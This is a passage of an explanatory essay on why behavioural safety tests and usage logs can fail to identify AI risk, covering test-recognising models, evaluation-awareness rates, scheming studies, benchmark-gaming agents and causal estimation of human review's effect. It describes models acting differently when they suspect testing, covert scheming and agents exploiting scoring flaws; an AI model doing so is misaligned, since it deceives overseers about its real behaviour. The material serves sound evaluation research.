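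An earlier pilot with 24 question sets gives better evidence of that. In the 232 cases where a model answered the original question correctly, it kept its answer after an irrelevant edit 92% of the time but gave the correct new answer after a relevant edit only 17% of the time. General unreliability would not produce such a large gap, but a reluctance to answer "unknown" might, because "unknown" was the correct answer after every relevant edit in the pilot. Neither model got all 36 cells right for any question set.

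### A clean result depends on the list

A collision shows that the metric is not identifiable, once the tester has checked that the assumptions allow both systems. Failing to find a collision is much weaker evidence that the metric is identifiable, because someone could still think of a system that creates one.

If the refusers also include a system that refuses benign requests in tests but is otherwise sound, the plan that was sufficient before no longer is. Collecting responses to harmful and benign requests only in deployment-like contexts can't distinguish this system from the sound one. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of refusing and answering across the four cells. If the list contains them all, the plan needs every cell, because for each cell there is a system that differs from the sound one only in that cell.

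The same argument applies to the 36 cells. With three possible answers per cell, there are 3³⁶ possible patterns, or about 150 million billion. The two-cell plan is known to work for seven of them. If Luo and colleagues had included every pattern, no plan smaller than 36 cells would have worked.

The target property depends only on the responses in those 36 cells. The full plan records all of them, so it determines the property for any policy that always responds the same way in a given cell, whether or not that policy was listed. But this covers only the questions asked, and readers will probably want to know something broader, such as whether the model follows the meaning of the premises.

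Luo and colleagues point out a flaw in their own design. Relevant edits replace a premise, while irrelevant edits add one, and the two kinds also differ in length and wording. A model could therefore have passed all 36 cells in the pilot by answering the original questions correctly and saying "unknown" whenever it noticed a replaced premise, without working out what the replacement implied. Two reviewers labelled 96 edited questions without seeing the intended answers and agreed on all of them, but that confirms only that the answers are clear. Irrelevant edits that also replaced a premise would distinguish this shortcut from real reasoning.

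Engineers who test machines with hidden internal states have the same difficulty. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) explains that, without further assumptions, no set of tests is guaranteed to reveal every fault in every possible machine. Testers therefore specify a *fault domain*, the set of machines the real one might be, and call their tests complete only for that set. A common choice is all machines with at most *m* internal states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that testers usually have no sensible way to choose a small *m*, and that the test suite grows exponentially with the number of states beyond those in the specification.

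The growth arises because a machine can work like a combination lock. If it accepts ten different inputs, it needs only a few spare states to behave well until it receives one particular code. There are 1,000 possible codes of three inputs and a million of six. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can reliably work out a machine's behaviour from experiments if the number of states is unknown, although a great many such machines can still be deciphered. Nobody has a small bound on the number of states for a large language model.

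Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this limit for AI systems. The theorem assumes that the tests cover a finite set of interactions, that systems may react to signs of being tested, and that the list contains two systems that match on everything tested but differ elsewhere. No behavioural test of that kind can then distinguish the two. The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption, but an unrestricted list always satisfies it, because for any safe system the list also includes one that differs only in a single untested interaction.

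So such tests alone cannot prove that a system would *never* do something. The problem is less serious for rates. If the company draws its test sessions at random from real use, and the assistant behaves the same way in them as in real sessions, unlimited data would cover every kind of session that occurs. The harm rate is then identifiable, even though a finite sample will miss most possible sessions.

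Santos-Grueiro also simulated agents crossing a grid containing lava. Every test layout had blue guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. Across 100,000 test episodes, a robust agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that took risky shortcuts when guardrails were scarce failed 0.008% of the time. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut agent 48.4%. A tester who thought to vary the guardrails as deployment does would therefore see the shortcut agent fail at least once in ten episodes with a probability of 1 − 0.516¹⁰, or 99.9%.

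Some triggers are harder to guess. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that becomes unsafe on inputs that make up a small share ε of tests but a larger share δ of real use. For any method based on *m* random tests, the worst-case expected error in the estimated deployment risk is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is the difference in average harm between triggering and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trigger appears in one test in a million and one real session in ten, and L = 1, this is 2.5 percentage points with no tests and still about 2.3 points after 100,000. It takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once. Strictly speaking, this isn't a collision, because unlimited tests would reveal the difference, but for most testers it might as well be one.

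### Choosing the systems to list

Trivial systems should go on the list first, because they are easy to think of and can score surprisingly well. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that does nothing scores 38%, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In some tasks, the correct action is to deny a refund and leave the database unchanged, so doing nothing produces the correct database. An agent that outputs all the data scores 40%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a summarization task in which an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing anything. The scoring program gave it full marks, although its own validity check had flagged the submission as invalid.

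It also helps to split the claim into parts and invent systems that each fail on only one part. The claim that the assistant is sound covers harmful requests, benign requests and context. The blanket refuser fails only on benign requests, and the test-only refuser fails only when the context changes. If the planned data can't distinguish one of these systems from a sound one, the tester knows which part of the claim has no support.

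Every regular feature of the test, like the guardrails and the replaced premises, suggests another entry, since a system could rely on it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* has an example from CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight each other. The task was to design one strong program, but each opponent played 100 rounds in a row and the programs kept some memory between rounds. The agent therefore wrote a program that tried two stock strategies and then stuck with the more successful one. A tester who had listed "memory persists between rounds" as a feature of the test could have predicted this.

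A system that responds to signs of testing belongs on the list even without evidence that the model in question does so, because such systems are easy to make. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters to give one label after a system prompt that signalled a test and another after one that signalled deployment, and it made no errors on new requests. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts, the model gave the intended label in only 16% of 2,880 cases, so varying the wording of a test can help expose a switch this crude.

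The people who wrote the evaluation plan may not be the best at finding unsafe systems that would pass it. Software engineers use mutation testing, in which they deliberately introduce faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), researchers give a language model a problem, a correct solution and the tests, and the model writes an altered program. They then run the programs that pass against a larger set of tests to find out which are really faulty. A safety tester could similarly give a language model the evaluation plan and ask it to describe an unsafe system that would pass. The tester would still have to check each suggestion by hand, but that takes minutes, and one valid suggestion is enough to show that the plan is inadequate.

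Companies can reasonably leave out systems that seem far-fetched if they write down each exclusion as an assumption, such as "the assistant does not react to the format of our tests", so that a reviewer can disagree with it. Otherwise, a short list of systems makes the plan look better than it is.

### Systems that behave randomly

Language models often give different responses to the same request, so a list of systems with fixed responses omits much of what a real model might do. It would miss the collision in *The Evaluation Differential* between a model that switches its behaviour with the context and one that behaves at random in both contexts. For random systems, the tester has to write down the probability of each possible record, and two systems collide when these probabilities are the same for both.

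Luo and colleagues included one random policy, which sometimes acts like the ideal updater and sometimes shows inertia. The full plan distinguished it from all seven fixed policies but could not recover exactly how often it did each. Repeated, independent runs of the same cells would fix this problem, because the proportion of correct answers after relevant edits would equal the proportion of ideal behaviour.

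Repetition isn't always enough. Consider an assistant whose behaviour varies from session to session but stays the same within a session. The company wants to know the share of sessions in which it is sound, and it sends one request per session, either harmful or benign, in a deployment-like context. Add a *contrarian* to the list, which answers harmful requests and refuses benign ones. The four pure systems are easy to tell apart, but two mixtures of them are not:

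| Mixture | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests answered | Sound sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half sound refuser, half contrarian | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half blanket refuser, half test-only refuser | 50% | 50% | 0% |

More sessions of the same kind would only confirm the two 50% figures. The company can tell the two mixtures apart if it sends both requests in the same session and stores the responses together. In the mixture that includes the sound refuser, the assistant answers exactly one of the two requests in every session, while in the other mixture it answers both or neither.

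## Effects of safeguards estimated from usage logs

In the searches described so far, the tester chose which requests to send. Companies also estimate the effects of their safeguards from usage logs, where the company's rules determined which sessions got the safeguard. Those rules usually depend on risk, so sessions with and without the safeguard differ in other ways.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, and its staff review some sessions as they happen and can step in. The company wants to know how much review lowers the share of sessions that end in an incident. The true figures, which the company doesn't know, are:

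| Risk level | Share of sessions | Share reviewed | Incident rate without review | Incident rate with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| High | 20% | 90% | 20% | 10% |

Review halves the incident rate at both risk levels, but comparing all reviewed sessions with all unreviewed ones would suggest that review makes incidents almost five times as likely. Out of 10,000 sessions, staff review 800 low-risk ones with 4 incidents and 1,800 high-risk ones with 180, so 7.1% of reviewed sessions end in an incident. The unreviewed sessions are 7,200 low-risk ones with 72 incidents and 200 high-risk ones with 40, so their incident rate is 1.5%.

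The cause is *confounding*, which occurs when something, here the risk level, affects both whether a session gets the safeguard and how the session turns out. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software that sends harder questions to a larger model. The harder questions can make the larger model look worse than it is.

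Usage logs can greatly overstate a safeguard's effect. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied whether users leave a chatbot after it refuses a request. Users of Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, the gap was only 3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Models refuse risky prompts more often, and the people who send such prompts are more likely to leave regardless of how the model responds.

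### Causal graphs and back-door adjustment

A *causal graph* sets out the assumptions about what affects what. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly affect the second. A two-headed arrow marks a common cause that the log doesn't record. The graph for the review example has three arrows:

- risk → review
- risk → incident
- review → incident

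Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. By leaving out a two-headed arrow between review and incident, the company asserts that nothing except the risk level affects both.

The *do-operator* distinguishes what happened from what would happen under a change. P(incident | review) is the incident rate among sessions that staff chose to review, while P(incident | do(review)) is the rate if staff reviewed every session. In the graph, do(review) deletes only the arrow from risk to review, because risk no longer determines which sessions staff review. The target quantity is the difference between P(incident | do(review)) and P(incident | do(no review)).

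The raw comparison goes wrong because of the path review ← risk → incident. This is a *back-door path*, meaning that it connects the safeguard to the outcome but starts with an arrow into the safeguard. A set of logged variables Z meets the *back-door criterion* if it satisfies two conditions:

1. No variable in Z is an effect of the safeguard.
2. Z blocks every back-door path.

Adjusting for a common cause, or for a variable in the middle of a chain, blocks the path. If two arrows on a path meet at a variable, that path is already blocked, and adjusting for the variable can open it. Adding more variables to Z can therefore make the estimate worse.

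If Z meets the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

In the review example, Z is the risk level:

- **With review:** 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%
- **Without review:** 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

High-risk sessions make up 69% of reviewed sessions but 20% of all sessions, so the raw comparison weights them at 69% and the adjustment weights them at 20%.

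*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) matches the formula's three assumptions to the steps of its derivation. The first step, splitting the overall rate by risk level, is arithmetic and needs no assumption. The next step uses the reviewed high-risk sessions to represent all high-risk sessions. This requires *exchangeability*, which means that reviewed and unreviewed sessions at the same risk level would have turned out alike under the same treatment. It also requires *positivity*, which means that sessions at each risk level have some chance of being reviewed and some chance of not being reviewed. The last step requires *consistency*, which means that "review" in the log is the same thing as "review" in the claim. If some logged reviews were five-second glances, the estimate applies to a mixture of glances and proper reviews.

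### If the log omits the risk level

Suppose the company never recorded the risk level. The log then contains only three facts: staff reviewed 26% of sessions, 7.08% of those ended in an incident, and so did 1.51% of the rest. The following two worlds both fit, even with the same mix of risk levels and the same pattern of review:

| | World A: review halves incidents | World B: review does nothing |
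|---|---|---|
| Low risk, without and with review | 1% and 0.5% | 1.29% and 1.29% |
| High risk, without and with review | 20% and 10% | 9.65% and 9.65% |
| Logged rate, reviewed sessions | 7.08% | 7.08% |
| Logged rate, unreviewed sessions | 1.51% | 1.51% |
| Rate if staff reviewed everything | 2.4% | 2.96% |
| Rate if staff reviewed nothing | 4.8% | 2.96% |

This is a collision, so the plan doesn't identify the effect of review. Unreviewed sessions with incidents are 1.12% of all sessions. The reviewed 26% could have had any incident rate without review, so the overall no-review rate is anywhere from 1.12% to 27.12%. By the same reasoning, the rate with universal review would be between 1.84% and 75.84%. The identified interval for the effect of review therefore runs from a decrease of about 25 points in the incident rate to an increase of about 75. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in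 *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, note that worst-case bounds of this kind always include zero, so they can't show that a safeguard helps without further assumptions.

### Do-calculus and the ID algorithm

Failing to find a suitable Z doesn't prove that an effect is unidentifiable, because sometimes another formula works. Judea Pearl's *do-calculus* (1995) provides three rules for turning an expression that contains "do" into one that contains only logged quantities. The graph determines when each rule applies:

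1. Add or drop an observation if it carries no further information about the outcome.
2. Replace an action with an observation if no open back-door path connects the two variables.
3. Add or drop an action if it has no effect on the outcome.

We can derive the adjustment formula using two of these rules. We first split P(incident | do(review)) by risk level. Rule 3 lets us replace P(risk | do(review)) with P(risk), since review doesn't change how risky a session already was. Rule 2 lets us replace P(incident | do(review), risk) with P(incident | review, risk), because conditioning on risk blocks the only back-door path.

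The *front-door* formula shows what the rules add. Suppose the log omits the risk level, but review can affect incidents only by cutting off the agent's network access, which the log does record. Write X for review, Z for network access and Y for an incident. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, give the formula, written here with X′ for the review status that the inner sum runs over:

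P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_Z P(Z | X) Σ_X′ P(X′) P(Y | X′, Z).

The first factor is the effect of review on network access, which can be estimated directly from the log because the two have no common cause. The inner sum is the effect of network access on incidents, adjusted for review to block the back-door path. Combining them gives the full effect of review on incidents, even without a record of the risk level.

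The weak assumption is that the risk level affects network access only through review. A reviewer would surely cut off access more often in sessions that look dangerous, and then the formula fails. *Beyond the back-door* (Plečko, Bradač and colleagues) reports that statisticians have made the same objection to the front-door method in general. The paper also uses random causal graphs of several types to test how often the more general methods matter. For most types, back-door adjustment was enough in over 85% of the cases where the effect was identifiable. Random graphs aren't a sample of real safety studies, but few applied studies use anything beyond back-door adjustment either, so it is a sensible place to start.

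Do-calculus doesn't specify the order in which to apply its rules. The *ID algorithm*, a seven-line recursive procedure that Ilya Shpitser and Pearl published in 2006, solves this problem. It discards variables that cannot affect the outcome, splits the rest into groups whose members share unlogged causes, works out each group's contribution and combines the results. Lodato and colleagues explain that it either returns a formula or reports failure, and that its running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

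*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the logged distribution, some sequence of the three rules will produce a formula for it. When the ID algorithm fails, it has found a structure in the graph called a *hedge*. According to *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018), a graph with a hedge always allows a collision. The smallest example is a safeguard and an outcome with an unlogged common cause, as in the log without risk levels. The algorithm therefore searches for collisions among all the systems a given graph allows, including those nobody thought to list.

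This guarantee covers *non-parametric* questions, where the graph specifies which variables may affect which but not the shape of any relationship. If the algorithm fails, the effect might still be identifiable with an extra assumption, such as that all effects are linear, or with data from an experiment.

### Software

The programs need three inputs, none of which is the log itself. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) gives an example for the R package dosearch with the same three-arrow graph as the review example. With the variables renamed, the inputs are:

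- **Available data:** P(incident, review, risk)
- **Query:** P(incident | do(review))
- **Graph:** review → incident, risk → review, risk → incident

The package reports that the query is identifiable and prints the adjustment formula. To check the plan without risk levels, the user would remove risk from the available data and run the package again.

Packages differ mainly in what they do beyond checking identifiability. When an effect isn't identifiable, the R package causaleffect returns the hedge, which shows the planner which part of the causal graph prevents identification (*Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018)). In Python, DoWhy and Ananke can also estimate the effect from data. In *Causal identification with Y₀*, Hoyt, Bakker and colleagues (2025) describe their Python package as having the most complete set of identification algorithms, including some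 that combine logs with experiments. The Python package partialid, released with *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026), is designed to calculate bounds on effects that aren't identifiable.

### If staff review every high-risk session

Now suppose the company records the risk level but staff review all high-risk sessions. The graph is the same as before, so the software still returns the adjustment formula. But the formula uses the incident rate for unreviewed high-risk sessions, which can't be calculated because there are no such sessions.

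The software's answer is correct but conditional. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) explains that when the ID algorithm reports failure, the effect is unidentifiable even if positivity holds, but when it reports success, the result can be relied on only if certain positivity conditions hold. The planner has to check those conditions separately by examining the rules that assign the safeguard.

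Low-risk sessions contribute 0.8 × 1% = 0.8 points to the no-review rate. High-risk sessions could have had any incident rate from 0 to 100% without review, so they contribute between 0 and 20 points. The no-review rate is therefore between 0.8% and 20.8%. With universal review the rate is still 2.4%, so review could lower the rate by as much as 18.4 points or raise it by as much as 1.6.

Susmann and colleagues derive this type of bound in general. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the width of the bounds equals the share of cases that never get one of the two treatments, here 20%. Unlike the bounds for an unlogged common cause, these can exclude zero if that share is small enough. With the example's incident rates, they would show that review helps if high-risk sessions were less than about 4.8% of the total.

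The company has several ways to get a more useful answer:

- **Assume that review never makes things worse.** High-risk sessions would then have an incident rate of at least 10% without review, and the lower bound on the no-review rate rises from 0.8% to 2.8%.
- **Assume that review has the same proportional effect at both risk levels.** This gives a no-review rate of 4.8%. The figure is correct here, but only because the example was built that way, and the log contains no evidence for the assumption.
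- **Ask a different question.** The log does identify the effect of reviewing low-risk sessions while continuing to review every high-risk one. Reviewing all of them gives an incident rate of 2.4%, and reviewing none of them gives 2.8%. This is enough to decide whether to extend review to low-risk sessions, but not whether the high-risk reviews are worthwhile.

Positivity can also hold in principle but fail in a particular sample. Zivich and colleagues call this failure *stochastic* and treat it as a problem of estimability. They call a failure in principle *deterministic*, which is a problem of identifiability. If staff review 99.9% of high-risk sessions, the effect is identifiable, but 10,000 sessions will contain only about two unreviewed high-risk ones.

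A table of counts may not show whether everyone in a group was treated by chance or because nobody in it could go untreated. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group received the treatment. Even if each person had a 1% chance of going without it, all 15 would still receive it 86% of the time. The company can find out which explanation applies in its own logs by reading its review policy.

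Kireyev ran into this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts. The estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of the risky prompts, so the log had too few answered prompts to compare with the refused ones. Kireyev therefore left the model out of the main results, and points out that logs may provide the least evidence about the models whose refusals a company most wants to assess.

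### Wrong graphs and untestable assumptions

Every result so far assumes the graph is correct. Suppose a log shows that agents used a dangerous tool in 20% of unreviewed sessions and 10% of reviewed ones. Whether or not staff reviewed the session, the incident rate was 20% in sessions where agents used the tool and 1% in sessions where they didn't. So 4.8% of unreviewed sessions and 2.9% of reviewed sessions ended in an incident.

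If reviewers prevent incidents by stopping agents from using the tool, tool use is an effect of review, and the company shouldn't adjust for it. Assuming there is no confounding, the effect is the raw difference of 1.9 points. But if the agent decides on the tool first and staff review fewer of the sessions that use it, tool use is a common cause of review and incidents. The company should adjust for it, and the effect is zero. The data are identical in both cases, so the ID algorithm's answer depends on the graph it is given.

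Timestamps would show which event came first. If nothing in the log shows the order, *DoWhy* (2021) suggests drawing several causal graphs and repeating the analysis under each. If the answers differ, the plan should treat the effect as unidentified until someone can rule out one of the graphs.

Analysts can sometimes use data to show that a graph is wrong. A missing arrow often implies that two variables should be unrelated once the analyst adjusts for others, and Hoyt and colleagues include tools for testing such implications. But the review graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it has no such implications to test against the logs. A graph with an additional unlogged common cause would fit the logs equally well.

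The most serious worry is that something the logs don't record affects which sessions get reviewed. Suppose reviewers use their own judgement within the high-risk group and skip sessions that look harmless. Without review, the sessions they chose to review might have had an incident rate of 30%, compared with 20% in the ones they skipped. The true no-review rate would then be 0.8% + 0.2 × (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 30%) = 6.6%, and the adjusted figure of 4.8% would understate the benefit of review.

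Companies can check exchangeability more easily than most medical researchers can, because software often decides which sessions get a safeguard. If the software uses only a risk score and a random number, and the log stores the score, the company can confirm exchangeability by reading the code. It can't do this if people choose the sessions. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and other logged context are enough for back-door adjustment even when software routes the requests, since many logs omit some of what the software used.

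Kireyev relies on a different source of chance, the variation in whether the same model refuses or answers a prompt. For example, two users sent Vicuna-13b identical requests for a violent speech. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. But most matched prompts are only similar, so the model may have reacted to a difference in style that also predicts whether the user would stay. Kireyev therefore calculated how strongly such a hidden factor would have to affect refusals to overturn each result. In six of the 13 main comparisons, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal. This calculation helps readers judge how fragile an estimate is, but it doesn't show whether such a factor exists.

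### Users and agents who affect one another

The adjustment formula also assumes that a safeguard in one session doesn't change what happens in another. Attackers can easily break this assumption by retrying in new sessions. Suppose 1,000 attackers try the same harmful request, and staff review a random half of sessions and always stop the request in those. Each blocked attacker opens new sessions until one goes unreviewed. Harm then occurs in every unreviewed session and in no reviewed one, so an analyst comparing the two groups would conclude that reviewing half of sessions prevents half of the harm. It actually prevents none, because all 1,000 attackers eventually succeed, although reviewing every session would have stopped them all.

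The comparison can also understate the effect of review. If reviewers ban the attackers they catch, unreviewed sessions become safer too. AI agents that share messages or memory cause the same problems, because an agent that a reviewer stops may pass its task to another agent.

Kireyev's logs contain many such retries. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals appeared to make users 8.2 points more likely to continue, but 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups. They make the model generate a new response, which often contained the content it had first refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Kireyev also widened the confidence intervals to allow for repeat users, but notes that this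 corrects the standard errors and not the interference.

Frauen and colleagues add that users and models adapt to each other over time. An effect estimated from last year's logs may no longer hold once attackers have learned how the safeguard works.

### Why experiments can't settle every question

One objection is that graphs and logs are unnecessary because AI systems, unlike patients, can be queried at will. A tester can send the same request a thousand times with a filter on and a thousand times with it off.

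If a claim concerns only what a system outputs for given inputs, and the tester has the same system, a direct experiment is better than any log. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a model's performance on a specified set of tasks, under a specified measure of error, is identifiable. The effect of a filter on a fixed set of requests is identifiable too. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a defence for AI agents by running 14 tasks repeatedly with it on and off. In the condition designed to create a conflict, unauthorised outcomes fell from 17 in 70 runs without the defence to 2 in 70 with it. The researchers decided when the defence was on, so confounding by risk level can't explain the difference.

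But the company's claim was about incidents in real use, which also depend on people. Querying the model doesn't show whether a blocked user gives up, rephrases the request or goes to a competitor. It also doesn't show what a user does with a harmful answer, or what harm a block prevented.

Testers could replace real users with users simulated by a language model, but *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such experiments can be confounded like observational studies. Suppose a tester describes each simulated user as a 30-year-old student and randomly varies only whether the assistant refuses the request. The description leaves the user's other traits unspecified, and the model may simulate a more suspicious person when the assistant refuses. The two groups would then differ in more than the refusal, despite the random assignment.

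Experiments on real users would answer many of these questions, but companies can't always run them. In the review example, leaving 1,000 high-risk sessions unreviewed would cause about 100 extra incidents. Kireyev points out that testing refusals means deliberately answering risky requests, and that businesses that rent a model from a provider can't change when it refuses. Nobody can run a new experiment on how users reacted to a model in 2023. No experiment, however large, can show what would have happened in one particular session without review.

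Combining an experiment with logs can also answer a question that the logs alone can't. Hoyt and colleagues give an example in which smoking affects cancer partly through tar in the lungs, and an unrecorded factor affects both smoking and tar. The ID algorithm can't identify the effect of smoking on cancer from the observational data alone. But if a trial has measured the effect of smoking on tar, another algorithm can combine that result with the observational data and return a formula for the effect on cancer. The company could similarly run a harmless experiment to measure how review changes an agent's tool use, and estimate the link between tool use and incidents from its logs. It would still have to defend the assumption that no unlogged factor affects both tool use and incidents.

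## From test conditions to deployment

A company can run a perfectly randomised test and still get the wrong rate for real use, because it chose the test requests and setting. A simple correction is enough if real users send the same kinds of request in different proportions. But if the model behaves differently because the setting looks like a test, the test data can't be used to correct the error.

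### Reweighting the results

Suppose the company sorts requests into ordinary and risky ones. In tests, its assistant gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary requests and 4% of risky ones. The company made half of the test requests risky, so the overall test rate is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.05%.

Only 2% of real requests are risky. If the rate within each class stays the same, the rate in use is

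0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 4% = 0.178%.

The unadjusted figure is more than 11 times too high. The half-and-half design was still sensible, because 1,000 requests in the real proportions would have included only about 20 risky ones.

Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim worked out when a researcher can *transport* a result from one setting to another. They add a marker, S, to the causal graph, with an arrow from S to each variable that may work differently in the two settings. Adjusting for a set of variables Z is enough if S carries no further information about the outcome once Z is known. Here Z is the class of request, so the condition is

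P_test(harm | z) = P_use(harm | z) for every class z that occurs in use.

The rate in use is then

P_use(harm) = Σ_z P_test(harm | z) P_use(z).

The tests must also include every class that occurs in use, and the company must know the real mix of classes. The formula still holds if there is an arrow from S to the class of request, because it replaces the test mix with the real one, but it fails if there is an arrow from S straight to harm. Test data can't show whether such an arrow exists, because they contain no outcomes from real use.

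A small error in the assumed mix of requests has little effect on the estimated rate. Srivastava notes that the resulting error is at most τL, where τ is the distance between the assumed mix and the real one, and L is the difference in harm between the classes. If 3% of real requests are risky instead of the assumed 2%, the rate in use is 0.217%, which is 0.01 × 3.9 = 0.039 percentage points higher than estimated.

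Classes that are too broad can cause a larger error. Suppose half of the risky test requests were direct, with a harm rate of 1%, and half were disguised, with a harm rate of 7%. If 90% of risky requests in real use are disguised, the rate for the risky class is 6.4% instead of 4%, and the overall rate is 0.226%. The company can fix this by splitting the class if it knows how common disguised requests are. But splitting doesn't help if the model answers the same request differently when the context looks like a test.

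### How often models recognise a test

Developers now report test recognition in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. They measure it in two ways. *Verbalised* recognition means that the model writes that it may be in a test. *Latent* recognition means that researchers find signs of it in the model's internal activations. *The Evaluation Differential* collects several figures that Anthropic has published, and hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises those for Claude Mythos Preview:

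| Where | Kind of recognition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 | Verbalised | About 9% of transcripts |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Latent | About 26% of problems |
| A test of destructive actions in coding | Latent | 16% |
| Real Claude.ai conversations, with users' consent | Latent | Under 1% |
| Main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Latent | About 29% of transcripts |

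The two methods often disagree. In the Mythos Preview tests, 6.8% of turns showed clear latent recognition, but the model verbalised it in only about one in 23 of those turns (0.3% of all turns). In another 0.8% of turns, the model verbalised recognition but the internal method found nothing clear. A further 9.4% were ambiguous. Counting only what a model writes would therefore miss most of the recognition that researchers can detect.

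Anthropic's later system cards describe the problem but do not solve it. In May 2026, Anthropic reported concerning hints that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised tests, though the effects on its behaviour appeared modest. In June, Anthropic called the rates of test recognition in Claude Mythos 5 significant and said that the model did not always verbalise it. Anthropic also found significantly more verbalised recognition in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, adds that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. If so, the model's written reasoning is an even weaker guide to whether it suspects a test.

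Models can also recognise tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. This measures whether models can tell the difference, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

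The evidence on whether models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. The strongest evidence that they do comes from joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, the training they used reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose, and when they added such reasoning, it fell. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the change in behaviour can be attributed to it.

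Simple comparisons are less convincing. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. But more blatant hazards may make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so the comparison is confounded in the same way as usage logs. *SayDo* also found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour in a test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, then decided that it was probably expected to pour, and poured.

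*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which verbalised recognition of a test had little effect on reasoning models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which researchers directly changed models' awareness of tests, and the effect varied between models in size and direction. Evaluators therefore can't use the rate at which models recognise tests to correct the harm rate.

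Some evaluators have withheld results because of this. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it decided not to publish the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for the same reason.

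### The Evaluation Differential

What matters is how much the behaviour changes, which is what the Evaluation Differential (ED) measures. If P_T is the average rate of some behaviour on a fixed set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in deployment-like ones, then

ED = P_T − P_D.

The grader must score the same output the same way in both contexts, or the difference will include changes in grading. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model can have a large ED for scheming and none for refusals. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, a non-zero ED on identical tasks means there is an arrow from S to the behaviour, and reweighting by task type won't remove the ED.

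A pooled score doesn't identify ED. If a share *w* of the contexts are test-like, the pooled score is

s = wP_T + (1 − w)P_D.

Raising P_T by (1 − w)h and lowering P_D by wh leaves *s* unchanged but raises ED by *h*. Any such change produces a collision, as long as both rates stay between 0 and 100%. This generalises the earlier example of two models that both averaged 0.5.

A pooled score can still limit ED. If half the contexts are test-like and the pooled rate is 5%, the rate in each half is between 0 and 10%, so ED is between −10 and +10 points. An ordinary safety evaluation limits ED less because all its contexts are test-like. With P_T = 5%, the deployment rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so ED could be between −95 and +5 points.

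*The Evaluation Differential* works through an example of what this can do to a safety claim. A developer observes scheming in 5% of test runs and claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests an ED of −20 points, because the model schemes less when it recognises a test. Then

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% + 20% = 25%.

The claim fails, although the test seemed to support it by a margin of 5 points. In general, a claim that the rate is at most τ fails whenever ED is below P_T − τ, which is −5 points here.

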